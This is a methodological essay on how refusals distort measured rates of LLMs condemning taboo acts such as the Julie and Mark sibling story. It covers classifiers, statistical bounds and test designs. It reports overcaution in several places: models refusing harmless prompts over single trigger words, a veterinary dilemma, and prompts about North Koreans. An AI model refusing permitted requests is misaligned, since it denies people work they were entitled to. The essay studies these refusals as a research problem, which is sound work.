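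Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4 percent. A rule that relies on "I'm sorry" would therefore make newer models look more willing to answer than they are. Punctuation can also stop a rule from working. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, had to convert curly apostrophes to straight ones in 134 replies from OpenAI's o3 before the search patterns would work.

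Other lists of refusal phrases flag too many replies. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that its patterns labeled more replies as refusals than human coders did, and that the two agreed on only 80 percent of replies. Where the phrase appears also matters. In a hand check for *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), 63 of 67 flagged replies were real refusals, including all 54 that opened with a refusal phrase. The four false alarms were long, substantive answers with such a phrase in the middle.

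Moral questions cause a further problem because some refusal lists contain words a model would use to condemn an act. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with "no," or "it is not ethical". Lim and colleagues' list includes "unethical", "harmful" and "illegal". It matched human labels well, but they applied it only to replies that had already abstained from answering trivia questions. Applied to the sibling story, the first list would count "No, it wasn't OK" as a refusal, and the second would count "What they did was unethical" as one. Both would still count "Yes, it was OK" as an answer, so using either list would lower the condemnation rate.

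Replies with disclaimers can be lost in the same way. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used search terms that include "as an ai" and dropped matching replies from most of its tasks. That rule would drop the disclaimer in the table along with the verdict that follows it. In the disinformation task, the researchers kept refusals and scored them as correct. That score may be right for a refusal to confirm a falsehood, but the sibling story has no correct answer, so a refusal can't count as one.

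### Models as judges

A model that reads the whole reply usually classifies it more accurately than matching against a list of phrases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard matched the human consensus on 96.3 percent of replies, compared with 90.0 percent for phrase matching. Each pair of the three human annotators agreed on between 89.7 and 95.3 percent of replies. They disagreed about replies that partly complied, so a better classifier would not have removed the disagreement.

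Weaker judge models can mislabel many replies. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people reread 500 replies that a small open model had labeled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2 percent of them. This kind of check finds only replies wrongly labeled as refusals. Finding the refusals that a judge missed also requires reading a sample of the replies it labeled as answers.

Language-model judges are less reliable about moral content than about whether a model refused. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting around rules and used GPT-5.4 to classify the replies. Two human reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused outright (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93). They agreed with it less on whether the model had considered the rule's legitimacy and whether it had cited some independent harm (kappas between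 0.50 and 0.59), and GPT-5.4 reported each more often than the reviewers did.

Judges could make the same mistake with taboo stories. If a model declines to discuss Julie and Mark and adds that healthy families depend on respect and trust, a judge might read this as condemning the siblings, although the model could have added the same sentence to almost any refusal about families. Judges can also miss criticism that is only implied. Li and colleagues have one category for general principles of this sort and another for suggestions that imply criticism by recommending something better. On the second, GPT-5.5 agreed only moderately with the human labels (a kappa of 0.585), and Claude Opus 4.8 found only 6 of the 20 cases that people had marked.

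Written rulings on borderline cases reduce guesswork. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge six of them. For example, a reply containing only phrases like "it's important to note" counts as a refusal, and a request for missing text counts as ambiguous. Rulings written for harmful requests need to be adapted for moral questions, where a cautious sentence may come just before a verdict.

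Judges do very well when a model states its decision plainly. Huang's two judges agreed on 99.3 percent of the free-text replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a decision, never about which decision it had made. For taboo stories, this suggests that people should first check the replies where it is unclear whether the model gave a verdict.

### How much the definition changes the count

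Even if every reply is coded correctly, the refusal rate depends on which classes a researcher counts as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous protein. Three LLM judges placed each reply on a five-step scale.

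| Reply | Share of all replies | Strict refusal | Lenient refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 52.8% | no | no |
| Partial answer with caveats | 15.8% | no | yes |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a narrower question | 1.1% | yes | yes |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% | yes | yes |
| Off-topic, cut off or empty | 1.3% | no | yes |
| **Refusal rate** | | **30.2%** | **47.3%** |

Nearly all of the 17-point gap comes from partial answers. A disclaimer followed by a verdict similarly mixes caution and content, so a lenient rule could classify many verdicts on a taboo story as refusals. Weidener and colleagues give two versions of the strict rule. In their methods section they add direct refusals to unusable replies, but in their results section they add them to indirect refusals. The two versions differ by only 0.2 points here, but they could differ by far more for a model that tends to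 deflect.

They also counted filter blocks as direct refusals. All four Claude models refused all 15 extra prompts that any careful model should decline, and every refusal was a filter block.

Himmelreich found that the definition of a refusal had an even larger effect on a moral question. The study asked GPT-4o 1,000 times to say yes or no to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. Many replies opened with an apology and then discussed the dilemma without deciding. GPT-4o refused 13.7 percent of the time if only curt refusals count, and 43.6 percent if every reply with refusal wording counts. The "yes" and "no" shares were 30.3 and 20.7 percent under both definitions. Verdicts can thus be much easier to count than refusals, which is a good reason to publish the number of each kind of reply so that readers can calculate the totals themselves.

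### Whether a refusal is itself a condemnation

The scheme above records no verdict for a plain refusal. Someone could object that the refusal is itself a verdict, because a company that trains a model to avoid stories about incest has applied a norm, which the model follows when it refuses. OpenAI's rubric for GPT-4 gives this objection some support, since it listed incest among illegal kinds of sexual content.

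People also express disapproval by declining to talk. McHugh and colleagues give the example of a coworker who starts to share a secret told in confidence. The listener changes the subject, treating the gossip as wrong without criticizing it. A user who asks about Julie and Mark and gets "I can't discuss this" may also infer disapproval, especially if the model adds that the topic is harmful. Li and colleagues worry that moralizing refusals could shame users, but they analyzed only the replies, not users' reactions to them.

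These points show that a refusal can have a moral origin and a moral effect, but not what the model would have answered. A company may steer a model away from a subject because of the law, bad publicity or the chance that the user is a child, and none of these reasons depends on thinking the siblings did wrong. How a user interprets a refusal is a fact about the user, and a study of what models teach people should measure it separately.

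Models also refuse where no wrongdoing is in question. Some of the Claude configurations in Huang's study would not answer a veterinary dilemma however the question was put, and models can also refuse requests for clinical information. If refusing meant condemning, these configurations would have condemned both of the vet's options.

Himmelreich's results show that refusals are not a safe basis for claiming that a model condemns an act. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge. When the prompt named the dilemma without describing it, OpenAI's o3-mini refused 86 times out of 100, said "no" 12 times and said "yes" twice. Counting refusals as condemnations would put 98 percent of replies against pushing. When the prompt described the scene in full, the model never refused, and 71 of its 100 replies favored pushing. The new wording may have changed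 the model's answer as well as removed the refusals, so it is unknown what the 86 missing answers would have been.

Himmelreich considers the objection that a refusal may reflect moral training, or even sophistication, but rejects it for GPT-4o because the model often discussed the trolley problem at length after saying that it could not answer, and because its refusal rate changed within nine days although the prompt and model version did not. The second reason is stronger, since a person can decline to give a verdict on principle and still discuss the case, but a principle that appears or disappears when a company changes its servers is hard to attribute to the model.

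*Blind Refusal* contains evidence both for and against reading refusals as moral verdicts. Pattison and colleagues wrote requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and models declined 75.4 percent of them. In 56.5 percent of those refusals, the judge found that the model had examined whether the rule deserved obedience. The true share is probably lower, because the judge tended to see such reasoning too often, and a model that examined a rule could still have sided with it. Even so, many models apparently saw the case against a rule and declined to help anyway. But models helped with 24.6 percent of these requests and only 4.2 percent of requests to evade fair rules. Refusals therefore follow moral differences to some extent, but too loosely for a single refusal to reveal a model's verdict.

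The same problem arises with people, as when the Scottish committee dismissed the incest petition without debate. Its stated ground was that there was "no public interest" in taking the matter further, which is a reason not to discuss incest whether or not it is wrong. The chair's views are known only from the reported "abhorrent" remark. The other members may have agreed, or they may have thought the petition hopeless or feared the headlines. The vote had a moral consequence because it left the ban in place, but an observer can't infer from it how many members would have called the act wrong. For a model, the closest equivalent to the chair's remark would be a verdict on the same act from an occasion when it did answer.

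## How missing answers distort a condemnation rate

A researcher who records no verdict for a refusal still has to report a condemnation rate for the story. How misleading that rate can be depends on how often the model refused, which she can count, and on the unobservable verdicts it would have given if it had answered.

### The arithmetic

Call the share of trials without a verdict r. Among the trials that did produce a verdict, call the share that condemned the act a. The unknown is m, the share of the missing verdicts that would have been condemnations. The condemnation rate over all trials is then

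(1 − r)a + rm

where the first term comes from the answered trials and the second from the rest.

A researcher who drops the refusals reports a, the condemnation rate among the answered trials. Her error, a minus the full rate, is r(a − m), where r is the share of trials the model refused and m is the rate at which it would have condemned the act in those trials. The error is zero if the model never refuses or if m equals a. Her figure is too high if the model would have been more lenient in the refused trials, and too low if it would have been harsher.

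The share m is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting m to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper bounds on the full rate, (1 − r)a and (1 − r)a + r. The bounds differ by r, so if a model refuses one trial in five, the range is 20 percentage points wide.

Suppose a researcher sends the Julie and Mark story to a model 100 times. The model refuses 60 times, calls the act wrong 30 times and says it was not wrong 10 times, so r is 0.6 and a is 0.75. If she drops the refusals, the condemnation rate is 75 percent. Counting them as condemnations gives the upper bound of 90 percent, and counting them as acceptance gives the lower bound of 30 percent. If the model would have condemned the siblings in only a tenth of the trials it refused, the full rate would be 36 percent, and the 75 percent figure would be 39 points too high.

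She could also keep refusals as a third category and report 30 percent wrong, 10 percent not wrong and 60 percent refused, which requires no guess about m. But a reader who sees only the 30 percent may think the model is lenient, although it condemned the siblings three times as often as it excused them.

### Comparing stories and comparing models

Researchers usually want to compare rates. Suppose the researcher also sends the model a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are unrelated and nothing else changes. The model never refuses this version and condemns the couple 5 times in 100. She then sends the sibling story to a second model, which never refuses and condemns the siblings 60 times in 100.

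| Treatment of the first model's refusals | First model, siblings | Gap to the unrelated couple | Compared with the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75% | 70 points | 15 points harsher |
| Counted as condemnation | 90% | 85 points | 30 points harsher |
| Counted as acceptance | 30% | 25 points | 30 points more lenient |

Whatever the missing answers would have been, the first model condemns the siblings more often than the unrelated couple, by between 25 and 85 points. The ranking of the two models is uncertain, because the second model's 60 percent lies inside the first model's range of 30 to 90 percent. The first model is harsher only if it would have condemned the siblings in more than half of the trials it refused.

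Missing answers can also distort averages over several stories. Suppose the first model also condemns a corpse story and an animal story in all 100 trials of each. Pooling all the verdicts gives a condemnation rate of 96 percent (230 of 240), while averaging the three stories' separate rates gives 92 percent. The pooled rate is higher because the sibling story, on which the model is most divided, accounts for only 40 of the verdicts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses the average of the separate rates for its main results and the pooled rate as a check.

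Missing answers can distort averages over models in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings of moral acceptability in nine languages. GPT-4o refused some of the stories in Mandarin and Japanese, and DeepSeek refused some in Mandarin. The study flagged every combination with more than 20 percent refusals, but it averaged the affected ratings over whichever models had answered. If GPT-4o is stricter than the others, its absence alone would make the Mandarin ratings look more lenient.

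### Refusals hidden in token probabilities

Some researchers calculate a rating from the model's token probabilities instead of using its written reply. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and some providers return the most probable tokens with their probabilities. If the question asks for a rating from 0 to 4, the researcher can get an average rating from a single call by multiplying each digit by its probability and adding up the results.

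*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) scored some models on the Moral Foundations Vignettes by multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results, using the three most probable tokens. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "3" a probability of 0.2, and "I", the first word of "I can't help with that", a probability of 0.3. The score is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2, or 2.6. If the researcher first rescales the probabilities of the two digits to add up to 1, the score is 2.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.7.

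People gave the sanctity scenarios 2.8 on average, so this model would look slightly more lenient than people by one method and much harsher by the other. Yet the only ratings it was at all likely to give were 3 and 4. The unscaled sum treats the refusal as a 0, "not at all wrong", and is therefore the lower bound. Treating the refusal as a 4 gives the upper bound, 3.8. The rescaled 3.7 is what the researcher gets by dropping refusals. The formula that Kirgis prints has no rescaling, so any probability that fell on refusal words would have made a model look more tolerant. (Kirgis could get probabilities only for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and averaged ten written answers for the rest, so a distortion of this kind would have affected some companies and not others.)

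Rescaling can also distort results. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) takes the twenty most probable tokens, keeps those that match an answer option and rescales their probabilities. When no option has a usable probability, it assigns every option the same one. On a scale from 0 to 4, a model that was certain to refuse could then receive a 2, "somewhat wrong".

Rescaling can even produce verdicts for a model that never gives any. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token scores with written replies for six open models. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused about half of the survey questions on public issues. It also refused every question in the "moral scenario" part of a well-known knowledge test, so it failed that part completely when the researchers scored its written replies, but the first-token method still gave it a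 score. Those models are old, but any method that scores only the answer options will miss refusals in the same way.

A simple precaution is to publish the total probability that the valid answers received. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports this total for each condition, calls it coverage, and sets a condition aside for most purposes if its coverage is below 0.90. The example above has a coverage of 0.70, so it would be set aside. With taboo vignettes, though, this rule would remove the stories that provoke refusals, so it is better to keep them and give the bounds.

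### Why the missing verdicts may differ from the others

Dropping refusals does no harm if the missing verdicts resemble the observed ones. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians still use the three classes that grew out of his work. Answers are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the case, as when a faulty connection loses every twentieth reply. They are missing at random if their absence depends only on things the researcher has recorded, such as the story or the date. They are missing not at random if their absence also depends on what the answer would have been.

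A model's refusals could be of this last kind for two opposite reasons. A company might have trained its model never to seem to approve of incest, so that the model refuses mostly when it would have excused the siblings. Then m is lower than a, and dropping refusals overstates condemnation. Or the model might refuse mostly when it would have strongly condemned them, perhaps because its training discouraged moralizing. In that case m is higher than a, and dropping refusals understates condemnation. The 40 verdicts in the example are consistent with either explanation.

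Himmelreich's footbridge results suggest how far off the observed verdicts can be. On the short prompt, o3-mini gave few verdicts, and 86 percent of them opposed pushing. On the full description, it stopped refusing and at most 29 percent of its verdicts opposed pushing, though the added detail may also have changed some verdicts. The bounds from the short prompt, 12 to 98 percent, contain the 29 percent figure.

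Health surveys have the same problem. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* (McGovern, Marra and colleagues, 2015) examines a survey in rural South Africa in which 65 percent of women and 73 percent of men asked to take an HIV test declined. People who suspect they have the virus may be more likely to decline. Among the women who took the test, 24 percent had HIV. Imputation, which fills in missing results from recorded facts such as age and place of residence, raised the estimate to 27 percent.

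The researchers then used the fact that some interviewers were much better than others at persuading people to take the test. A reluctant woman who met a persuasive interviewer might agree, and her result is evidence about reluctant women in general. This raised the estimate for women to 33 percent, with a confidence interval of 27 to 40. For men, the three figures were 16, 18 and 25 percent. The method works only if the choice of interviewer is unrelated to who is infected. Without any such assumption, the formula above gives a women's rate between about 8 and 73 percent.

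The comparison with models is imperfect because a woman who declines a test still either has HIV or does not, while a model that refuses may have no verdict to report. The researcher therefore has to define m by specifying the conditions under which the model would have answered, such as a different wording or the filter switched off. Different conditions could give different values of m, but the bounds hold for all of them.

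### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski has argued since 1989 that researchers should start from bounds of this kind. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he derives them from the law of total probability, as above, and stresses that a larger sample does not narrow them, because it also contains more missing answers.

The sibling example illustrates his point. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) describes a standard way to calculate a confidence interval that allows for both chance and missing answers. With 100 replies, the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 95 percent. With 10,000 replies in the same proportions, it runs from about 29 to 90 percent. The extra data removes nearly all of the uncertainty due to chance but none of the uncertainty due to missing answers.

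The usual complaint is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in the 1950s and gave them up for this reason. Jiang and Ding similarly object that the extremes require every missing answer to fall on the same side, which is seldom realistic. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest report of what the data can support. Researchers can narrow it by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the result less credible. He thinks the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment.

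Manski's starting point seems right, though researchers will often want to go further, as his critics say. They might assume, for instance, that the first model would have condemned the siblings at least as often in the refused trials as in the others. Its range then shrinks from 30–90 to 75–90 percent, which makes it harsher than the second model. But the ranking now depends on that assumption, and o3-mini's answers on the footbridge dilemma are a reason to doubt it.

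### When weighting or imputation is defensible

Weighting counts some answered trials more heavily to stand in for similar trials that went unanswered. Imputation fills the gaps with predicted answers. In their usual forms, both assume that answers are missing at random. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which develops weighting for this field, states this assumption. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* points out that the data alone can't show whether the assumption is true.

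How an answer went missing can affect how believable the assumption is. It is most believable for a network failure. It is nearly as believable when a filter blocks the same prompt on some attempts and not on others, because the model has not yet written anything and the block can't depend on its verdict. For that one story, the trials that got through can fairly represent the ones that didn't, unless the blocks cluster on dates or settings where the model also answers differently. The assumption is less believable when a filter reads the finished reply, since a long condemnation might set it off when a short "It was fine" would not. A refusal in the model's own words could also depend on the verdict, for the reasons above.

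Jiang and Ding drop from the total any answers that are missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome, then calculate bounds on what is left. If 10 of the 60 missing replies in the example were network failures and 50 were refusals, the lower bound becomes 30 out of 90, or 33 percent, and the upper bound becomes 80 out of 90, or 89 percent.

That gain is small because most of the missing answers are still refusals. In an HIV survey in Malawi, by contrast, most results were missing because people had moved, were away or had taken tests whose results were lost. For women in the north in 2006, an earlier method had given bounds of 4.7 and 23.7 percent, and sorting the missing results by reason narrowed them to 5.8 and 6.7 percent. The risk is putting a reason in the wrong group. Jiang and Ding concede that being away from home might be related to HIV, and they recommend moving doubtful reasons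 from one group to the other to see how much the result changes.

Combining several sets of bounds can also narrow them. In an example of Manski's, the survival rates of three doctors' patients lie somewhere between 40 and 70 percent, 20 and 60 percent, and 50 and 100 percent. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50 and 60 percent, the range all three share. A researcher could do the same with three wordings of the sibling question that produce different numbers of refusals, if she assumed that the wording affects whether the model answers but not what it answers. If the three ranges had no value in common, either that assumption was false or chance had misled her.

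Some imputation is less cautious than it looks. To check its results, *GYROval* replaces each refusal with the most common answer to the same question. When a question has only two possible answers, this always produces the bound on the majority's side. In the sibling example, it would raise the condemnation rate from 75 percent to 90 and leave the lower bound of 30 untested.

### A refusal gap that the scores did not show

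Research on bias provides the clearest demonstration of what dropped refusals can conceal. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (November 2026), Kashif, Sadek and colleagues studied audits that compare how models write about different groups of people. Such audits often discard refusals before scoring. The researchers wanted to know what this loses and whether putting the refusals back would recover it.

Researchers generated two sets of 360 replies from three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The prompts described an American or a North Korean, usually with a mental health condition. For one set, the prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person or working with them. For the other, they asked what should be done in matters such as housing assistance. The researchers used a filter to find replies that contained phrases like "I can't" or had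 fewer than 50 characters, then checked the doubtful matches by hand.

Every confirmed refusal came from Llama. On the questions about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. On the questions about actions, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76. Discarding refusals would have removed these 154 replies and hidden Llama's much higher refusal rate on the North Korean prompts.

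Kashif and colleagues then scored the replies with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. Two were lists of biased or hurtful words, one was a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, and four were LLM judges. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals and two of the judges flagged nearly everything, so none of these three could show a difference. The table gives the ratios for the other four. A ratio above 1 means replies about North Koreans scored as more biased.

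| Instrument | Feelings, refusals dropped | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals dropped | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | none flagged | none flagged |

When the refusals were put back, the gap shrank on three of the four instruments. A polite refusal contains no biased language, so it usually scores as clean. Llama refused more of the North Korean prompts, so the North Korean group gained more clean replies and its average fell further. This is the formula with m close to zero. In the questions about actions, 122 of the 180 North Korean replies and 147 of the 180 American ones were not refusals. Scoring every refusal as clean should therefore multiply the ratio by 122/147,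 or 0.83, which takes Bias-Lexicon from 0.98 to 0.81, the figure the team found.

HurtLex seems to be the exception only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t". The word "can" is in the HurtLex list, so every refusal counted as hurtful. Once the researchers removed that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

The Llama judge flagged a refusal as unequal service in 10 of the 154 cases. It also flagged refusals about Americans this way, because it read one reply at a time and could not compare how often each group was refused. A better judge would have the same difficulty, since the gap appears only in a count of refusals across the two groups.

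The original search pattern also nearly hid the gap, because it did not match the curly apostrophe in twenty of Llama's refusals on North Korean prompts. Until the team corrected this, they counted those refusals as ordinary answers and got a ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.76 for the questions about actions.

Only one model in the study, a small one, refused anything, so the ratios can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. The researchers also note that North Korea may have triggered caution about sanctions rather than nationality. The same arithmetic still applies to taboo vignettes that compare siblings with an unrelated couple instead of two nationalities. A judge that has to say whether each reply calls the act wrong will answer "no" for a bare refusal, so the story with more refusals will look more acceptable than it should.

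### Filter blocks in an audit of TikTok

Even a very low rate of missing answers can matter if they are concentrated in one kind of item. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label a sample of about 5,300 videos as harmful or not harmful. The videos came from accounts set up as users of different ages in France, Italy and Sweden. Google's safety filter blocked 64 of the videos, about 1.2 percent, when the researchers submitted them as still frames with text, and 57 when they uploaded the videos whole.

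The filter blocked about 4.8 percent of videos found by searching for nudity and body exposure, and about 2.6 percent of those found by searching for sexually suggestive content. The figure was 0.7 percent for shocking content and at or near zero for gambling, drugs and dangerous challenges. The audit therefore lost the largest share of videos in the categories where harmful ones were easiest to find, and it probably undercounts harmful videos there. The percentages are rough because the researchers could assign a category only to videos that came from a keyword search, which made up 23 of the 64 blocked.

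Saffari and Pierri also calculated worst-case bounds, counting every blocked or unreadable item first as harmful and then as harmless. Italy's rate of 35.5 percent could have been from 35.0 to 36.5, France's 27.0 percent from 26.5 to 28.4, and Sweden's 28.0 percent from 27.5 to 29.5. Italy stays well ahead however the missing items are labeled. They say that the rest of the order holds too, but the ranges for France and Sweden overlap, so Sweden's one-point lead could disappear.

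Missing labels were a minor problem for the overall rates, and a smaller one than Gemini's accuracy, since its labels agreed only modestly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.42). But the overall rates include thousands of videos that no filter would block. A study of taboo vignettes has no such material to dilute the effect of missing answers, because all of its stories resemble the material that the filter blocked most often.

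### What a study should publish

The most useful thing a researcher can publish is a table of counts for each story and each model. It should list the times she sent the story, the technical failures, the filter blocks, the refusals, and the replies that called the act wrong or not wrong. Two-sided discussions without a verdict need their own column, since some readers will count them as missing answers and others as a position. A single refusal rate for the whole study is not enough. In the invented example, the model refused 60 percent of the sibling trials and none of the trials of the other story, so an average of 30 percent would misstate the rate for both.

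Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting two "channels" side by side: the refusal rate for each group and the score among the replies that answered. For a taboo study, these would be the refusal rate for each story and the condemnation rate among verdicts. They also want a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In their questions about feelings, 28 of the 160 scored American replies opened with a statement about being an AI, against 8 of the 137 North Korean ones. Refusals were more common for the North Korean group, so counting disclaimers and refusals together would have partly canceled out both patterns.

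Researchers should report bounds for each condemnation rate and for the difference in each comparison. It also helps to say what the missing answers would have to be for the conclusion to change. "The first model is harsher if it would have condemned the siblings in more than half of the refused trials" is more informative than a warning that refusals may have affected the results. Researchers should choose their main rule for refusals before they see the data, because in the example they could rank the models in either order if they were free to choose among the three rules.

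In a study of moral dilemmas, Huang left the two veterinary items out of the main analysis, which kept the other 18, and then checked whether the models that refused most also showed the largest yes-or-no bias. They did not. The largest biases appeared in configurations that refused less than 1 percent of the time, so refusals are unlikely to have produced the main finding. If condemnation rates in a taboo study rose and fell with refusal rates, the researcher would have to seriously consider whether refusals produced the result.

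Finally, the study should report the collection dates, the exact model names, whether the requests went through an API or a website, any added instructions, the reasoning and filter settings, and the limit on reply length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing the veterinary dilemma partway through one summer, although its name had not changed, so a refusal rate without a date may be impossible to reproduce. The study should also share the raw replies and the code that sorted them. Both were needed to trace Llama's uncorrected ratio of 1.15 to an apostrophe.

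## Test designs that separate reluctance to discuss from moral judgment

A full table of counts shows how often a model refused the sibling story, but not why. The model may avoid the subject of incest, react to a sexual word or decline to give moral opinions in general, and it may or may not also condemn the siblings. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary one feature of the test at a time and see whether the refusals, the verdicts or both change.

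### Crossing the act with the wording

A crossed design varies two features independently, so that every combination occurs. Here the features are the act and the wording. The couple in the story are either adult siblings or unrelated adults, and the story describes their night together either in sexually explicit terms or in plain ones. That makes four versions, and any two that differ in one feature only are a minimal pair. The researcher sends each version 100 times and records two outcomes: whether the model refused and, if it didn't, whether it called the act wrong. Suppose she gets these results:

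| | Explicit terms | Plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Adult siblings | 60 refusals; 30 of 40 verdicts "wrong" | 5 refusals; 71 of 95 verdicts "wrong" |
| Unrelated adults | 60 refusals; 2 of 40 verdicts "wrong" | 5 refusals; 5 of 95 verdicts "wrong" |

Explicit terms raise the refusal rate from 5 to 60 percent, both for the story about siblings and for the one about an unrelated couple. The wording doesn't change the verdicts, about 75 percent of which condemn the siblings and about 5 percent the unrelated couple. Disapproval of incest therefore doesn't seem to explain the refusals, since it should have made the model refuse the sibling story more often.

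Counting refusals as condemnations would make the model seem to condemn two unrelated adults in 62 percent of the explicit trials and 10 percent of the plain ones, although their behavior is the same in both. The plain version also gives a better estimate of how often the model condemns the siblings, because only five answers are missing and the upper and lower bounds are therefore only five points apart.

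Real models do react to single words in this way. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. They also tested the reverse on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, by adding a single word to each of 20 harmless prompts that it almost never refused. The added words came from the ten that a scan of the model's vocabulary had ranked as the strongest triggers, and they raised refusals by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. The highest-ranked words were sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime.

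The same experiment exposes a weakness of the crossed design. In 98.6 percent of those refusals, the model treated the unrelated added word as part of the request. Explicit terms in the sibling story could likewise make a model read an ethics question as a request for erotica. The model would then be answering different questions in the explicit and plain versions, so a difference in verdicts would be hard to interpret. The rankings also varied between models (the correlations with Qwen3.5-4B's ranking ran from 0.36 to 0.76), so a pair of words that differs mildly for one model may differ sharply for another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety tests should control their vocabulary, and the same advice applies to moral tests.

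Sometimes the design gives no answer at all. Suppose a second model produces this table:

| | Explicit terms | Plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Adult siblings | 95 refusals; 5 of 5 verdicts "wrong" | 92 refusals; 8 of 8 verdicts "wrong" |
| Unrelated adults | 4 refusals; 5 of 96 verdicts "wrong" | 3 refusals; 5 of 97 verdicts "wrong" |

Both outcomes now vary with whether the story includes the taboo act. The model may refuse because it condemns incest, or it may avoid the subject regardless of what its verdict would be, in which case the 13 verdicts that got through are a poor sample of those it would have given on all the stories. The table fits both explanations because every story with the taboo act is also about the taboo subject.

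It would help to add a fifth version of the story in which Julie and Mark consider sleeping together but decide against it, so the subject is still incest but nobody commits it. If the model also refuses this version 90 times in 100, the subject alone is enough to trigger the refusals. If it answers freely, the refusals depend on something about the completed act, though the cause could still be a rule about depicting incest rather than a judgment that incest is wrong.

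All these versions should say that the characters are adults, since the possibility that a minor is involved is a separate and good reason for a model to refuse. Researchers should again count filter blocks separately from model refusals, because explicit wording may trigger a classifier even when the model would have answered.

### A taboo without sex

The unrelated couple shows what happens when a story keeps the sex and loses the taboo. The reverse case needs a story that people find repugnant for some other reason. A well-known one comes from Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*. A car kills a family's dog in front of their house. They have heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the body and eat it for dinner. With a fourth story that is neither sexual nor taboo, the predictions are as follows:

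| Story | Refusals if sex is the trigger | Refusals if taboo is the trigger | Refusals if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult siblings sleep together | many | many | many |
| Unrelated adults sleep together | many | few | few |
| A family eats its dead dog | few | many | few |
| A family buries its dead dog | few | few | few |

The dog story is a fair comparison in that it bothers people about as much as a story about a brother and sister who kiss in secret. Haidt and colleagues interviewed 180 adults in Brazil and the United States, and 72 percent said it would bother them to see the family eat the dog, compared with 68 percent for the kissing. But 59 percent thought the kissing might harm someone, compared with 33 percent for eating the dog, so a difference in verdicts between the stories could come from perceived harm as easily as from sex. A model might also refuse the dog story,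 or a filter might block it, because of the dead animal, so a low refusal rate on it is easier to interpret than a high one.

The researchers also interviewed children, but the Philadelphia Board of Education refused to let them read the story about siblings kissing to pupils in its public schools. They replaced it with a story about a boy who makes himself vomit so that he can eat more candy. The board did not stop them from reading the dog story, so it was objecting to sex, or incest in particular, and not to repugnant stories in general. Its decision left the study without data on how the pupils judged the siblings, and their judgment can't be inferred from the board's refusal.

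### Asking about disgust and discomfort separately

Researchers can also ask the model directly whether the act in a story was wrong, whether it was disgusting, and whether the subject is uncomfortable to discuss. They ask each question in a fresh conversation so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

In a precedent from human studies, Haidt and colleagues asked six questions after each story. They first asked whether the act was very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK, then why, and then whether anyone was hurt. The fourth question was about feeling: "Imagine that you actually saw someone" doing this; "would it bother you, or would you not care?" Finally, they asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether two countries could both have acceptable customs if people did this often in one and never in the other.

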